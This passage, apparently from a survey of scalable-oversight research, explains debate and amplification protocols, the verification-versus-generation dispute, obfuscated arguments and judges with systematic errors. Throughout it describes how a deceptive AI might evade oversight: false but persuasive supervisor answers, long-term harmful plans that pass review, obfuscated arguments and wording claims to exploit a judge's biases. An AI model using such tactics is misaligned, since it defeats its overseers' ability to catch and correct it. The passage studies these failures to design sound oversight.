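Christiano answered that harmful aims appear in a group of well-meaning people only if some process of optimisation produces them. He hoped to combine the people so that their abilities improved without adding such a process, and he accepted that the original problem would return if the group did run one. He proposed finding simple tasks on which his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differ, and trying them. If a group solved a problem that none of its members could solve alone, and also rejected a harmful solution that someone had slipped in, that would be good evidence for Christiano's view.

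In 2022 Yudkowsky extended the objection to plans. He argued that a very capable system's output affects the world through a long chain of events, so people can't tell by inspecting the output whether the consequences will be good. He also expects failure on the first really dangerous attempt to be fatal, which would rule out learning by trial and error. Christiano replied that this does not match experience in research and development, where people in almost every field find it much easier to verify an idea than to come up with it.

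Yudkowsky's argument requires that every plan powerful enough to matter depends on something people couldn't check even with the agent's help. A single powerful plan that people could check step by step would refute it. Christiano's evidence comes from fields where experiments eventually expose mistakes and people survive them, so it is weaker evidence about plans that nobody can safely try.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

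John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that checking is not generally easier than making. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Computer scientists widely believe that solutions are easier to check than to find for a class of problems called NP, but that class consists roughly of the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth concludes that checking is easier than making among problems where checking is easy, which is a much less impressive claim.

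Christiano thought the example showed only that borderline cases are hard. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he may be unable to measure the excess, but he can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, he can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Other commenters added that whoever wrote the program should know why it halts, so the overseer can demand a proof and reject any that is too hard to follow.

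Wentworth replied that an adversary will look for products that seem fine and aren't, so the overseer won't know to send them back. He thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant death, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if errors in writing carried the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

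How often the overseer must catch cheating depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent gains 1 point when it cheats successfully and loses 4 when it is caught. Cheating then loses points on average if the overseer catches more than one attempt in five, so a mediocre checker can still train an agent not to cheat. But an overseer who catches one attempt in four is little use if a single success would be a disaster. Christiano's argument works best for rewards averaged over many products, and Wentworth's for single, irreversible decisions.

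Christiano conceded that an attacker can hide a problem in one place while the defender has to look everywhere. He thought AI systems could do the looking, because people can usually confirm a security hole easily once someone has pointed it out. He asked for an example of a real vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm, and said that in the entries he had seen from a contest for deceptive programs, laypeople could fairly easily recognise the attack once someone explained it. Wentworth thought the lack of examples proved little, since people would mostly fail to notice such vulnerabilities. He considered jury trials so unreliable that ordinary people must sometimes be unable to verify a flaw that a lawyer correctly identifies.

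Christiano's answer was to look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can also prove it by attacking the program. If competent reviewers often rejected such claims after careful study, and working attacks then proved the claims right, that would seriously weaken his position.

People can confirm every flaw a critic reports without knowing whether others remain. A report of no flaws is reassuring only if the critic would have found any serious one, and in an obfuscated argument even an honest critic can't locate the error. Some questions look even harder, such as one commenter's example of whether a sequence of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world. Nobody can settle that by pointing to one bad step, because the answer depends on what the agent could do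 next and how others could respond.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, extends the argument from programs to household goods. He believes that most things in his house are worse than they should be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, a badly placed chair and screen make his neck sore, but the pain starts so much later that he has trouble finding the cause. Manufacturers have little reason to fix problems that buyers don't notice. He expects that people who delegate alignment research to AI systems will likewise get the qualities they know how to check and miss others that matter.

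Several commenters objected that this is a different claim. Checking can be difficult and still be easier than making. For example, it is easier to find out whether a chair is comfortable than to build one. Wentworth responded that he needs only one property that is both hard to verify and necessary for survival, and suggested strategic deception as a candidate. Another commenter replied that deception comes in many forms, some of which people can detect, so testing for each form gives some evidence about how dangerous the system is.

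Wentworth thinks his view can be tested, but only with a lot of work, because it makes weak claims about a great many things. If people researched randomly chosen goods in depth and mostly found nothing worth fixing, he would be wrong about goods. One commenter reported that reading up on popular products had mostly revealed advantages they hadn't known about. A rival seller could also have pointed out the sore neck problem, and the buyer could have checked the claim by sitting at the desk for an afternoon. The example is therefore better evidence that buyers miss faults when they judge alone than that they would miss them with a critic's help.

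### Whether the supervisor keeps up with the planner

In December 2022 Christiano discussed the problem of long-term plans with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Christiano described a system with a planner, which proposes actions, and a supervisor, which answers a person's questions about what those actions would do. Both are parts of one model and learn from the same data. The planner gets reward when the person, with the supervisor's help, expects the plan to have good consequences. The supervisor gets reward when the person, after questioning it, judges its answers accurate.

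Alfour asked Christiano to suppose that the person and the supervisor can reliably judge plans up to one day ahead. The planner learns to avoid bad one-day plans. Later it learns to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that will do harm only much later. The supervisor finds nothing wrong, and the person approves it.

Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan years ahead without seeing the results of such a plan. He said it might reason from what it already knew, or improve its predictions, but the supervisor could do the same. Alfour suggested the planner might search the internet for techniques and try them one by one until the tenth worked. Christiano answered that the supervisor would see the results of all ten attempts.

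For Christiano's argument to work, the supervisor must share the planner's data and also include in its answers the beliefs the planner uses in its plans. He expected training to achieve this, because the supervisor can always report the planner's implicit beliefs and should learn to do something else only if that earns a better score. But a false, persuasive answer might earn a better score, and for a ten-year plan, no outcome is available to correct it. Christiano said his own work focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands a consequence but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding.

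An experiment could test which of the two views is right. Researchers would train the planner and the supervisor on short plans, then test them on longer ones whose results were known but kept out of the training. If the planner got better at long plans but the supervisor's answers about them did not improve, Alfour's worry would be justified. If both improved together, there would be much less reason for it.

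Alfour also worried that the planner might come to rely on tools and records outside the model, or become part of a larger system, until the supervisor saw little of what was driving events. Christiano objected that this attributes the difficulty of aligning the first system to a second one that it will build or join, without explaining why the second is hard to align. He expected AI systems to be better than people at handling such changes by the time the changes became serious. Alfour thought the changes could become serious very quickly. Christiano replied that faster AI systems would also find solutions faster, so Alfour would have to show that these systems would change in ways they were trying to avoid without getting better at preventing it. Alfour agreed that he needed to argue this.

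## What has been proved about debates before a faultless judge

Christiano's supervisor might learn to give false but persuasive answers if those scored better. Debate adds a second agent that gains by exposing such answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) arrived at the method while trying to understand amplification better, and proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Theorists have since worked out what a judge who never makes a mistake could learn from two debaters. Many of the conditions on their theorems concern how much computing the debaters can do.

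### The game

In this original version of debate, each agent chooses its own answer instead of defending an assigned side, and both may choose the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then decides which agent made the most useful true statement.

Suppose the question is where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge favours Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has nothing more to say that it expects would change the judge's mind. An agent that changes its answer partway through loses. The right answer may depend on every argument the agents could have made, but the judge follows only one line of argument.

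The method depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call central, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They consider whether this is true in a particular setting to be an empirical question. Where it is true, an agent trained to win should do best by telling the truth, because an equally able opponent would expose any lie.

### A false count exposed in ten steps

Irving and colleagues show how this could work with a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. The same method works for simpler counts. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many of 1,024 invoices lack a signature. The true number is 130, but Alice says 131 and Bob disputes it.

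Alice now has to give a count for each half of the pile. The two counts must add up to 131, or she loses immediately, so at least one of them is false. She says 71 and 60, when the true counts are 70 and 60. Bob picks the first half, and they repeat the process with those 512 invoices.

| Invoices in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 131 | 130 |
| 512 | 71 | 70 |
| 256 | 41 | 40 |
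| 128 | 22 | 21 |
| 64 | 13 | 12 |
| 32 | 7 | 6 |
| 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings one invoice is left, and Alice is committed to saying that it has no signature. The judge sees a signature on it and declares Bob the winner, having done ten additions and examined one invoice. Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but at least one of the counts she gave at each step would still have been false. If she had started with the true total, she could have given true counts throughout and won whichever halves Bob picked.

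In an amplification tree, every branch gets an answer. If each person in the tree can only add two numbers or look at one invoice, a count across 1,024 invoices needs 1,024 look-ups and 1,023 additions. A trained model can shorten this by giving the count for half the invoices at once, but then whoever receives that count has to trust it. In a debate, the opposing debater, Bob, has a reason to attack the count if it is false.

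Debate also doesn't need a person who can think of the right subquestions, because Bob chooses what the judge examines. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. An amplification tree has to get deeper as the list of destinations grows. Irving and colleagues note that amplification would do as well as debate if developers trained the model that asks the subquestions to expose inconsistent answers.

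The halving works only because Alice can't change her earlier numbers. Irving and colleagues found that such commitments also helped the honest agent in a small experiment, where two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could adapt. The classifier alone identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels.

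### Which questions a debate can settle

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. An amount of work is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP, which came up in Wentworth's argument, is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proof of any "yes" answer in polynomial time.

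PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits needs very little memory, but running it to the end takes about 10^30 steps. One problem in PSPACE is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Nearly all computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

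Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of supervising an agent. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in P. If an agent supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can settle questions in NP. If an opponent can then reply, the first agent has to find a statement that holds up against every possible reply, and each further turn lets the judge settle a harder class of question. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judging procedure for which optimal play over polynomially many turns gives the right answer.

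The theorem lets the designer choose a judging procedure to suit the problem, and assumes that the procedure never makes a mistake. A developer who uses people as judges can't design how they judge in the same way, and has to accept that they make mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy, and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

Optimal play also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the invoice debate, Bob could pick the false half because he had counted the invoices himself. With 2^100 items, the judge would need only 100 halvings, but Bob could never count even half of the items. If he guessed, and Alice put her error in only one half each time, he would expose her in about one of every 1,024 invoice debates, and practically never with 2^100 items.

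Debate also works less well when a simulation involves randomness. Without it, a debate can settle what the simulation will produce after a huge number of steps by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the run until one step is left. If each step includes some randomness, Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible and together lead to a very improbable result, and Bob can't point to any single step that is wrong.

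### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) address both problems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They require that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must use far less time than the debaters and consult human judgement only a few times, ideally a fixed number however long the task.

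The proofs represent human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. The debaters and the judge can all consult it. When the debaters do so, this stands for a model using its learned ability to predict what people would say, which takes no human time during the debate, whereas the judge's questions stand for asking real people. Human time is therefore measured by the number of questions the judge asks.

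In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the work, Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes T steps, each debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of questions people must answer stays constant. This result assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. It also assumes that the judge can read selected parts of the debate and that the participants can question separate copies of each debater that can't coordinate their answers.

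Real judgements vary from person to person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a three-in-four chance that a rater would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. To stop Alice from choosing convenient outcomes, each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine the outcome of each chance step.

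The theorem for variable judgements also requires that small changes in the judgements have a limited effect on the final result. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K times that amount. The number of questions put to people grows with K squared.

Suppose a plan passes only if 1,000 independent judgements are all "yes". If each has a 99.99% chance of being "yes", the plan passes about 90% of the time, but at 99.9% it passes only 37% of the time. This drop means that K is close to 600 or higher and K squared is more than 350,000, so asking people for all 1,000 judgements would take less work. If the plan needed only a majority of "yes" judgements, each with a 90% chance, K would be less than 3.

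A constant number of questions can still be very large. With K equal to 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million samples of human judgement. The theorem concerns only how the number grows, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

These theorems cover work that people could check by reading every step, given enough time. When the agent also has to come up with the plan, the theorems don't count the effort of finding it. They also require the debaters to predict human judgement very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people answer some of the questions wrongly.

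### How much the judge has to read

Reading the debate also takes up the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits (binary digits) that the judge must read from the debate and the question together. Only these bits count, so the debate itself can be enormous. The paper again allows the debaters unlimited computing power.

Suppose a circuit of s simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads that number, then Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a circuit of a million gates.

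The general theorem covers every question in PSPACE, and allows the judge a fixed hint for each length of question. For all these questions, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer to a million-bit question depends on every bit, the judge must read at least around 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 is enough for a question of that length, however complex the problem, but the proven upper limit can be higher. It is 43 bits if checking the debate takes a circuit of a trillion gates.

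Both numbers are tiny, but counting bits doesn't measure human effort. A person might read a sentence in a second but need a week to learn the concepts in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether the limit holds for debaters with bounded computing power, and whether debates between real language models follow the same pattern.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

In doubly-efficient debate, Bob has to find the wrong step, which can take too long when an argument branches. If each claim rests on 99 others, there are about 9.5 billion claims five levels down. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which Bob doesn't need to know where the error is.

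Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a single claim the judge can settle.

Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says 66 do when at most 49 do, at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong, and a random pick has at least a 26% chance of landing on one of them. If she says 50 do, a single wrong paper is enough to reverse the conclusion, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

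In a debate with d levels, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so repeating the debate about 4,700 times would expose Alice 99% of the time. With enough repetitions, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed honest results only on average across questions.

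This works only if a true claim can be split in a way that keeps ρ low at every level, Alice can find that split and answer all the subclaims correctly, and the judge is right about the last one. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if the debaters and the judge treat human judgement as a black box. When ρ is at least some value at every level, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement on the order of ρ^d times. An argument that fails if any of its 99 parts fails has a ρ of 99, so the protocol saves nothing over checking every part.

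### One model arguing alone

Someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer often has no opponent to argue against it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) also question whether developers can count on having two equally able models, one of which tells the truth.

A judge doesn't need a debate to check a claim about a precisely defined computation. A classic theorem shows that a polynomial-time judge can check any claim in PSPACE, with only a small chance of error, by putting random questions to one untrusted agent. But this method uses the exact definition of every step, and human judgements have no exact definition. According to Chen and colleagues, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-agent method works for every computation that includes black-box judgements. If a result depends on a million judgements all being right, one false judgement can change it. A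 judge with only one agent would have to check them all, whereas in a debate Bob can point to the false one.

Chen and colleagues found two kinds of computation that avoid this problem. One is a computation whose result stays the same even if a small share ε of the judgements are wrong. The agent lists all the judgements and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so the agent can't change the list later. It then proves that the listed judgements lead to its result, and the judge compares 2/ε randomly chosen entries with real human judgement.

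If the result can tolerate errors in 5% of the judgements, the judge makes 40 comparisons, however long the list is. If just over 5% of the list were wrong, the judge would find no errors about 13% of the time, and repeating the procedure lowers this risk. This version is secure only against an agent with polynomial computing power and relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. Other versions work against an agent with unlimited computing power but take the judge longer. All these versions need a complete description of the computation at the start.

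The other kind is a computation where the answers to all possible questions lie on a low-degree polynomial, a strong mathematical regularity. The judge then needs to check only one point. Chen and colleagues explain how to put a database into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement has this structure.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes the person the checker and allows for mistakes. A model argues for a fixed claim, and the person asks for details and checks them. The person can also ask for clarification, but only passed checks count as evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out.

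The first theorem limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the model says. It requires known limits on how often a false claim can pass each check and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The limit on false passes has to hold after any conversation, because the model's answers can influence what the person asks next. The second theorem guarantees a minimum chance of accepting a true claim if the threshold can be reached in the allowed rounds. That minimum is the product, over all the rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly.

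Adding checks makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also less likely to accept a true one. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, even allowing for the person's mistakes, and a true claim passes 98% of the time. With five checks, the person accepts a false claim at most about 3% of the time and a true one about 90% of the time. With ten checks, the figures are at most 0.1% and about 82%. More checks also leave the person less time and attention for each one.

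Zhang and colleagues use the example of an organiser who checks whether a conference schedule has conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one, a randomly chosen check finds the conflict one time in 20. The organiser would need 59 such checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements would be better. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail a large share of the possible checks.

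This arrangement resembles consultancy, but Zhang and colleagues try to limit the agent's influence by basing the verdict on passed checks rather than on how convincing the argument sounds. They have not yet tested the method with people. In simulations where a second language model did the checking, answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

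The method is easiest to apply when the checks come from mathematics. For example, a person can test a claimed product of two large matrices with a short random calculation that a wrong product fails at least half the time. Nobody has a comparable test for a transit design or a research plan, so we can't yet use the theorem to work out how many passed checks would justify accepting one.

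## Arguments too long to check, and judges with systematic errors

The theorems about debate assume that an honest opponent can find the flaw in a false argument, and that the judge then rules correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, and that argument depends on both assumptions. Debates between people have already shown how the search for a flaw can fail.

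### Physics debates with an error nobody could find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics problems, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had answered five reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

At first, dishonest debaters could avoid precise answers or exploit ambiguous words, so the researchers tightened the rules. Debaters had to break each answer into smaller claims, and the debate then focused on one of them. If a debater seemed to be reinterpreting an earlier statement, the opponent could question that debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

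Even under these rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which every step looked plausible, although both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. The honest debater could only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, someone could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

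An expert can know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing why the argument for it fails. For example, an engineer who knows that energy is conserved can immediately reject a perpetual-motion machine, but still spend days looking for the mistake in a hundred-step explanation of how it works. If the judge doesn't already accept that energy is conserved, the engineer has to argue for that too, and that argument may be just as long.

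Cryptography provides a cleaner example. A computer can quickly show that RSA-2048 is a product of smaller numbers, but no known method can find those numbers in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime, while the physics arguments had no such obvious feature to point out.

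They also give a recipe for such arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, because an "if" claim in logic is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. She can split each claim again in a similar way, using a new statement each time. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, of which exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which without working out whether the statements she picked are true.

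### A hundred steps and one unknown error

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. Exactly one is wrong, but neither Alice nor Bob, her honest opponent, knows which. Each step then looks 99% likely to be right. If Bob challenges one at random, the judge will nearly always find that Alice was right about it. To have a 95% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 95 different steps, so the debate would save the judge almost no work.

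Now suppose that all 100 of Alice's steps are right, her conclusion is true, and Bob is the liar. He can still say that one step must be wrong but that he can't tell which. The judge hears the same exchange in both cases. A judge who checked ten steps would find no error in the honest argument and, nine times out of ten, none in the dishonest one either.

Being 99% confident in each of 100 steps doesn't determine how likely it is that all of them are right. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 100 are right 37% of the time. But if exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that all 100 are right is zero.

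A judge could refuse to accept any long argument in which every step matters, but that would exclude a lot of honest reasoning. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The debaters' estimates for the most basic claims differed by at most four percentage points. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

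One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that such experience is hard to turn into an argument. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

The random checks that work for exactly defined computations don't help here. They rewrite the computation with polynomials, which spreads a single error widely because two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point. But the checker then needs to know what a step would produce if an input were, say, 7 instead of 0 for "false" or 1 for "true". A computer can calculate that from a formula, but a person judging a claim about icebergs can't answer it.

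Iterated amplification has the same weakness. The person may split a question into subquestions that the copies of the model can't reliably answer, and the resulting tree of subquestions can look as good as a sound one unless someone examines all of it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly, or if it would still hold even if several of its steps failed. They believe that neither kind of argument can justify many important decisions.

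### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Bob loses the 100-step debate because the rules make him point to an error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give him an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states how likely it is to be right.
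2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their errors are related.
4. These probabilities imply a new figure for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
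5. Alice picks a subclaim to examine next, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. At the last level, the judge's ruling replaces Bob's new figure.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first figure supports her answer. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

The stakes rise at each level by a factor of ρ, a measure of sensitivity that Li and colleagues also use. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε. The argument from 66 of 99 published papers had a ρ of about 4. An argument with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100.

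In the 100-step debate, Bob knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be wrong. These claims are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She picks a step, which Bob has rated 99% likely to be right, and says that this is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is right, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is wrong. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never had to find the error.

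Bob could also use this tactic dishonestly against a true argument. His gain depends on ρ, which the rules fix in advance. The table shows Alice's average reward for an argument with 100 necessary steps and a single split.

| Alice's conclusion | What Bob says | Reward if the rules set ρ at 4 | Reward if the rules set ρ at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Every step is right | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| True | Exactly one unknown step is wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 |
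| False, with one unknown error | Exactly one unknown step is wrong | 0 | 0 |

If ρ is 4, Bob does better by rejecting the true argument, since that cuts Alice's reward from 0.0625 to 0.01. If ρ is 100, he does better by telling the truth, but Alice's reward for honesty is then only 0.0001. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρ^d, as in Li and colleagues' protocol. Here that is about 100 debates. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but reaching single steps takes seven levels, so ρ^d is 2^7, or 128.

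Their main theorem is that an honest Alice earns at least a known minimum on average, whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she can answer all its subclaims correctly. If she often lies, a Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold her average reward below that minimum, even when her argument is unstable or obfuscated. So if training ends with Alice playing as well as she can against a Bob who always gives his best response, she will answer nearly every question correctly.

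That guarantee is an average over questions, and its conditions on Alice are strict. To guarantee that she is right more than 95% of the time, with a ρ of 4 and five levels, the theorem requires that her arguments be unstable on at most about one question in 410,000, and that she be unable to answer the subclaims no more often than that.

The proof also doesn't give a way to train Bob. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting any error in his probabilities that Alice could exploit, and each correction uses true answers that nobody has. This shows that a good enough Bob exists, but researchers would need experiments to see whether ordinary training finds one. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors later found and fixed the mistake.

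A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have similar abilities and use the same rules of thumb. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. He thought letting Bob see Alice's thoughts would help if the two were similar. This is the informed oversight condition again, except that here the opponent has to know what the agent knows.

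### Which arguments are too fragile

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a stable argument exists whenever a claim has enough independent evidence. A medical claim supported by many trials can meet the stability condition, and so can code whose tests overlap enough that a few bad ones wouldn't matter. But someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent, because three reports that rely on the same faulty measurement provide only one piece of evidence.

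Mathematical proofs generally fail the condition, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for the rest. But many safety arguments that can't be written in Lean can also be ruined by one wrong step. For example, a network is secure only if every way into it is closed, and Yudkowsky's program that solves Rubik's Cubes is harmless only if none of its functions does anything else. Anyone arguing for such claims has to find an argument that can survive a wrong step, or accept that the protocol will reject the claims even when they are true.

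A model may also learn things that it has no short argument for. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing translated text. It could learn what a word means from faint patterns across millions of sentences, and no short list of reasons would convey what it learned.

In her comments on the summary, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. An overseer could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty in 2020 was accepting the honest ones, and she doesn't think the new protocol can do that for the original physics examples. She sees more hope in the possibility that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find several independent lines of evidence. She also sees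 more hope in the possibility that someone may design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where the flaw in an argument was, if it had one.

Irving agreed with her. He added that most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem, which is why few researchers have studied it in detail. A good test would give honest and dishonest debaters equal skill and time, and measure whether judges could tell long true arguments from obfuscated ones. If they reliably could, the 100-step example would be mostly a theoretical worry.

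### Judges whose mistakes follow a pattern

In both kinds of debate, the judge must still rule correctly on the last claim. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces random mistakes, but not those the judge makes every time.

The debaters also influence which questions the judge gets. Suppose a judge is wrong only about claims with a double negative, which make up one in 1,000 ordinary questions. The judge is 99.9% accurate on ordinary questions, but a dishonest debater who words the last claim with a double negative will win every time. A judge with a predictable weakness can do much worse than the very weak judge in the mathematical model in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), who is close to guessing and so is right in about half of debates.

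In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. He lets Bob mark at most a share ε of all possible questions before the debate. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob answers it instead of the judge.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 100. If the judge's errors all lie within some set of 100 questions, an honest Bob marks that set and gives the right answers, and Alice can't exploit the errors. A dishonest Bob can use the same power to block a true claim. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any 100 wrong answers. A claim that needs a majority of 300 answers survives if all 300 support it, since 200 would remain. A claim that needs 100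 answers to all be right fails if Bob marks any of them. Arguments that are too fragile for prover-estimator debate therefore fail here too.

In this model, a dishonest Alice wins if she can lead the debate to an error that Bob had no marks left to cover. Under ordinary rules, Bob has no marks, so she wins if she can reach any error in her favour.

It also matters which questions the 1% refers to. If it means 1% of the questions people normally face, the strange questions that trained debaters produce might all fall within that 1%, and Bob could then overrule the judge on everything that came up. If it means 1% of the questions the debates reach, developers can see what those questions are but have less reason to believe that people answer 99% of them correctly.

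Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could choose ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. Irving suggested comparing ordinary verdicts with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". This second method bases ε on how much error the system can tolerate, so it gives no evidence that the judge's real error rate is below ε.

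A commenter on prover-estimator debate described a judge who always rates gloomy claims as unlikely. Alice, the prover, chooses the subclaims, so she can word them to suit this bias. Bob, the estimator, then has to disagree with the judge or contradict himself. Irving replied that a bias like this could make the outcome unsafe even if the judge worked through every branch of the argument without a debate. He worries about this in automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

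### Influence without a wrong verdict

A debater can also influence a judge who reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater, Alice, proves it, but she selects evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

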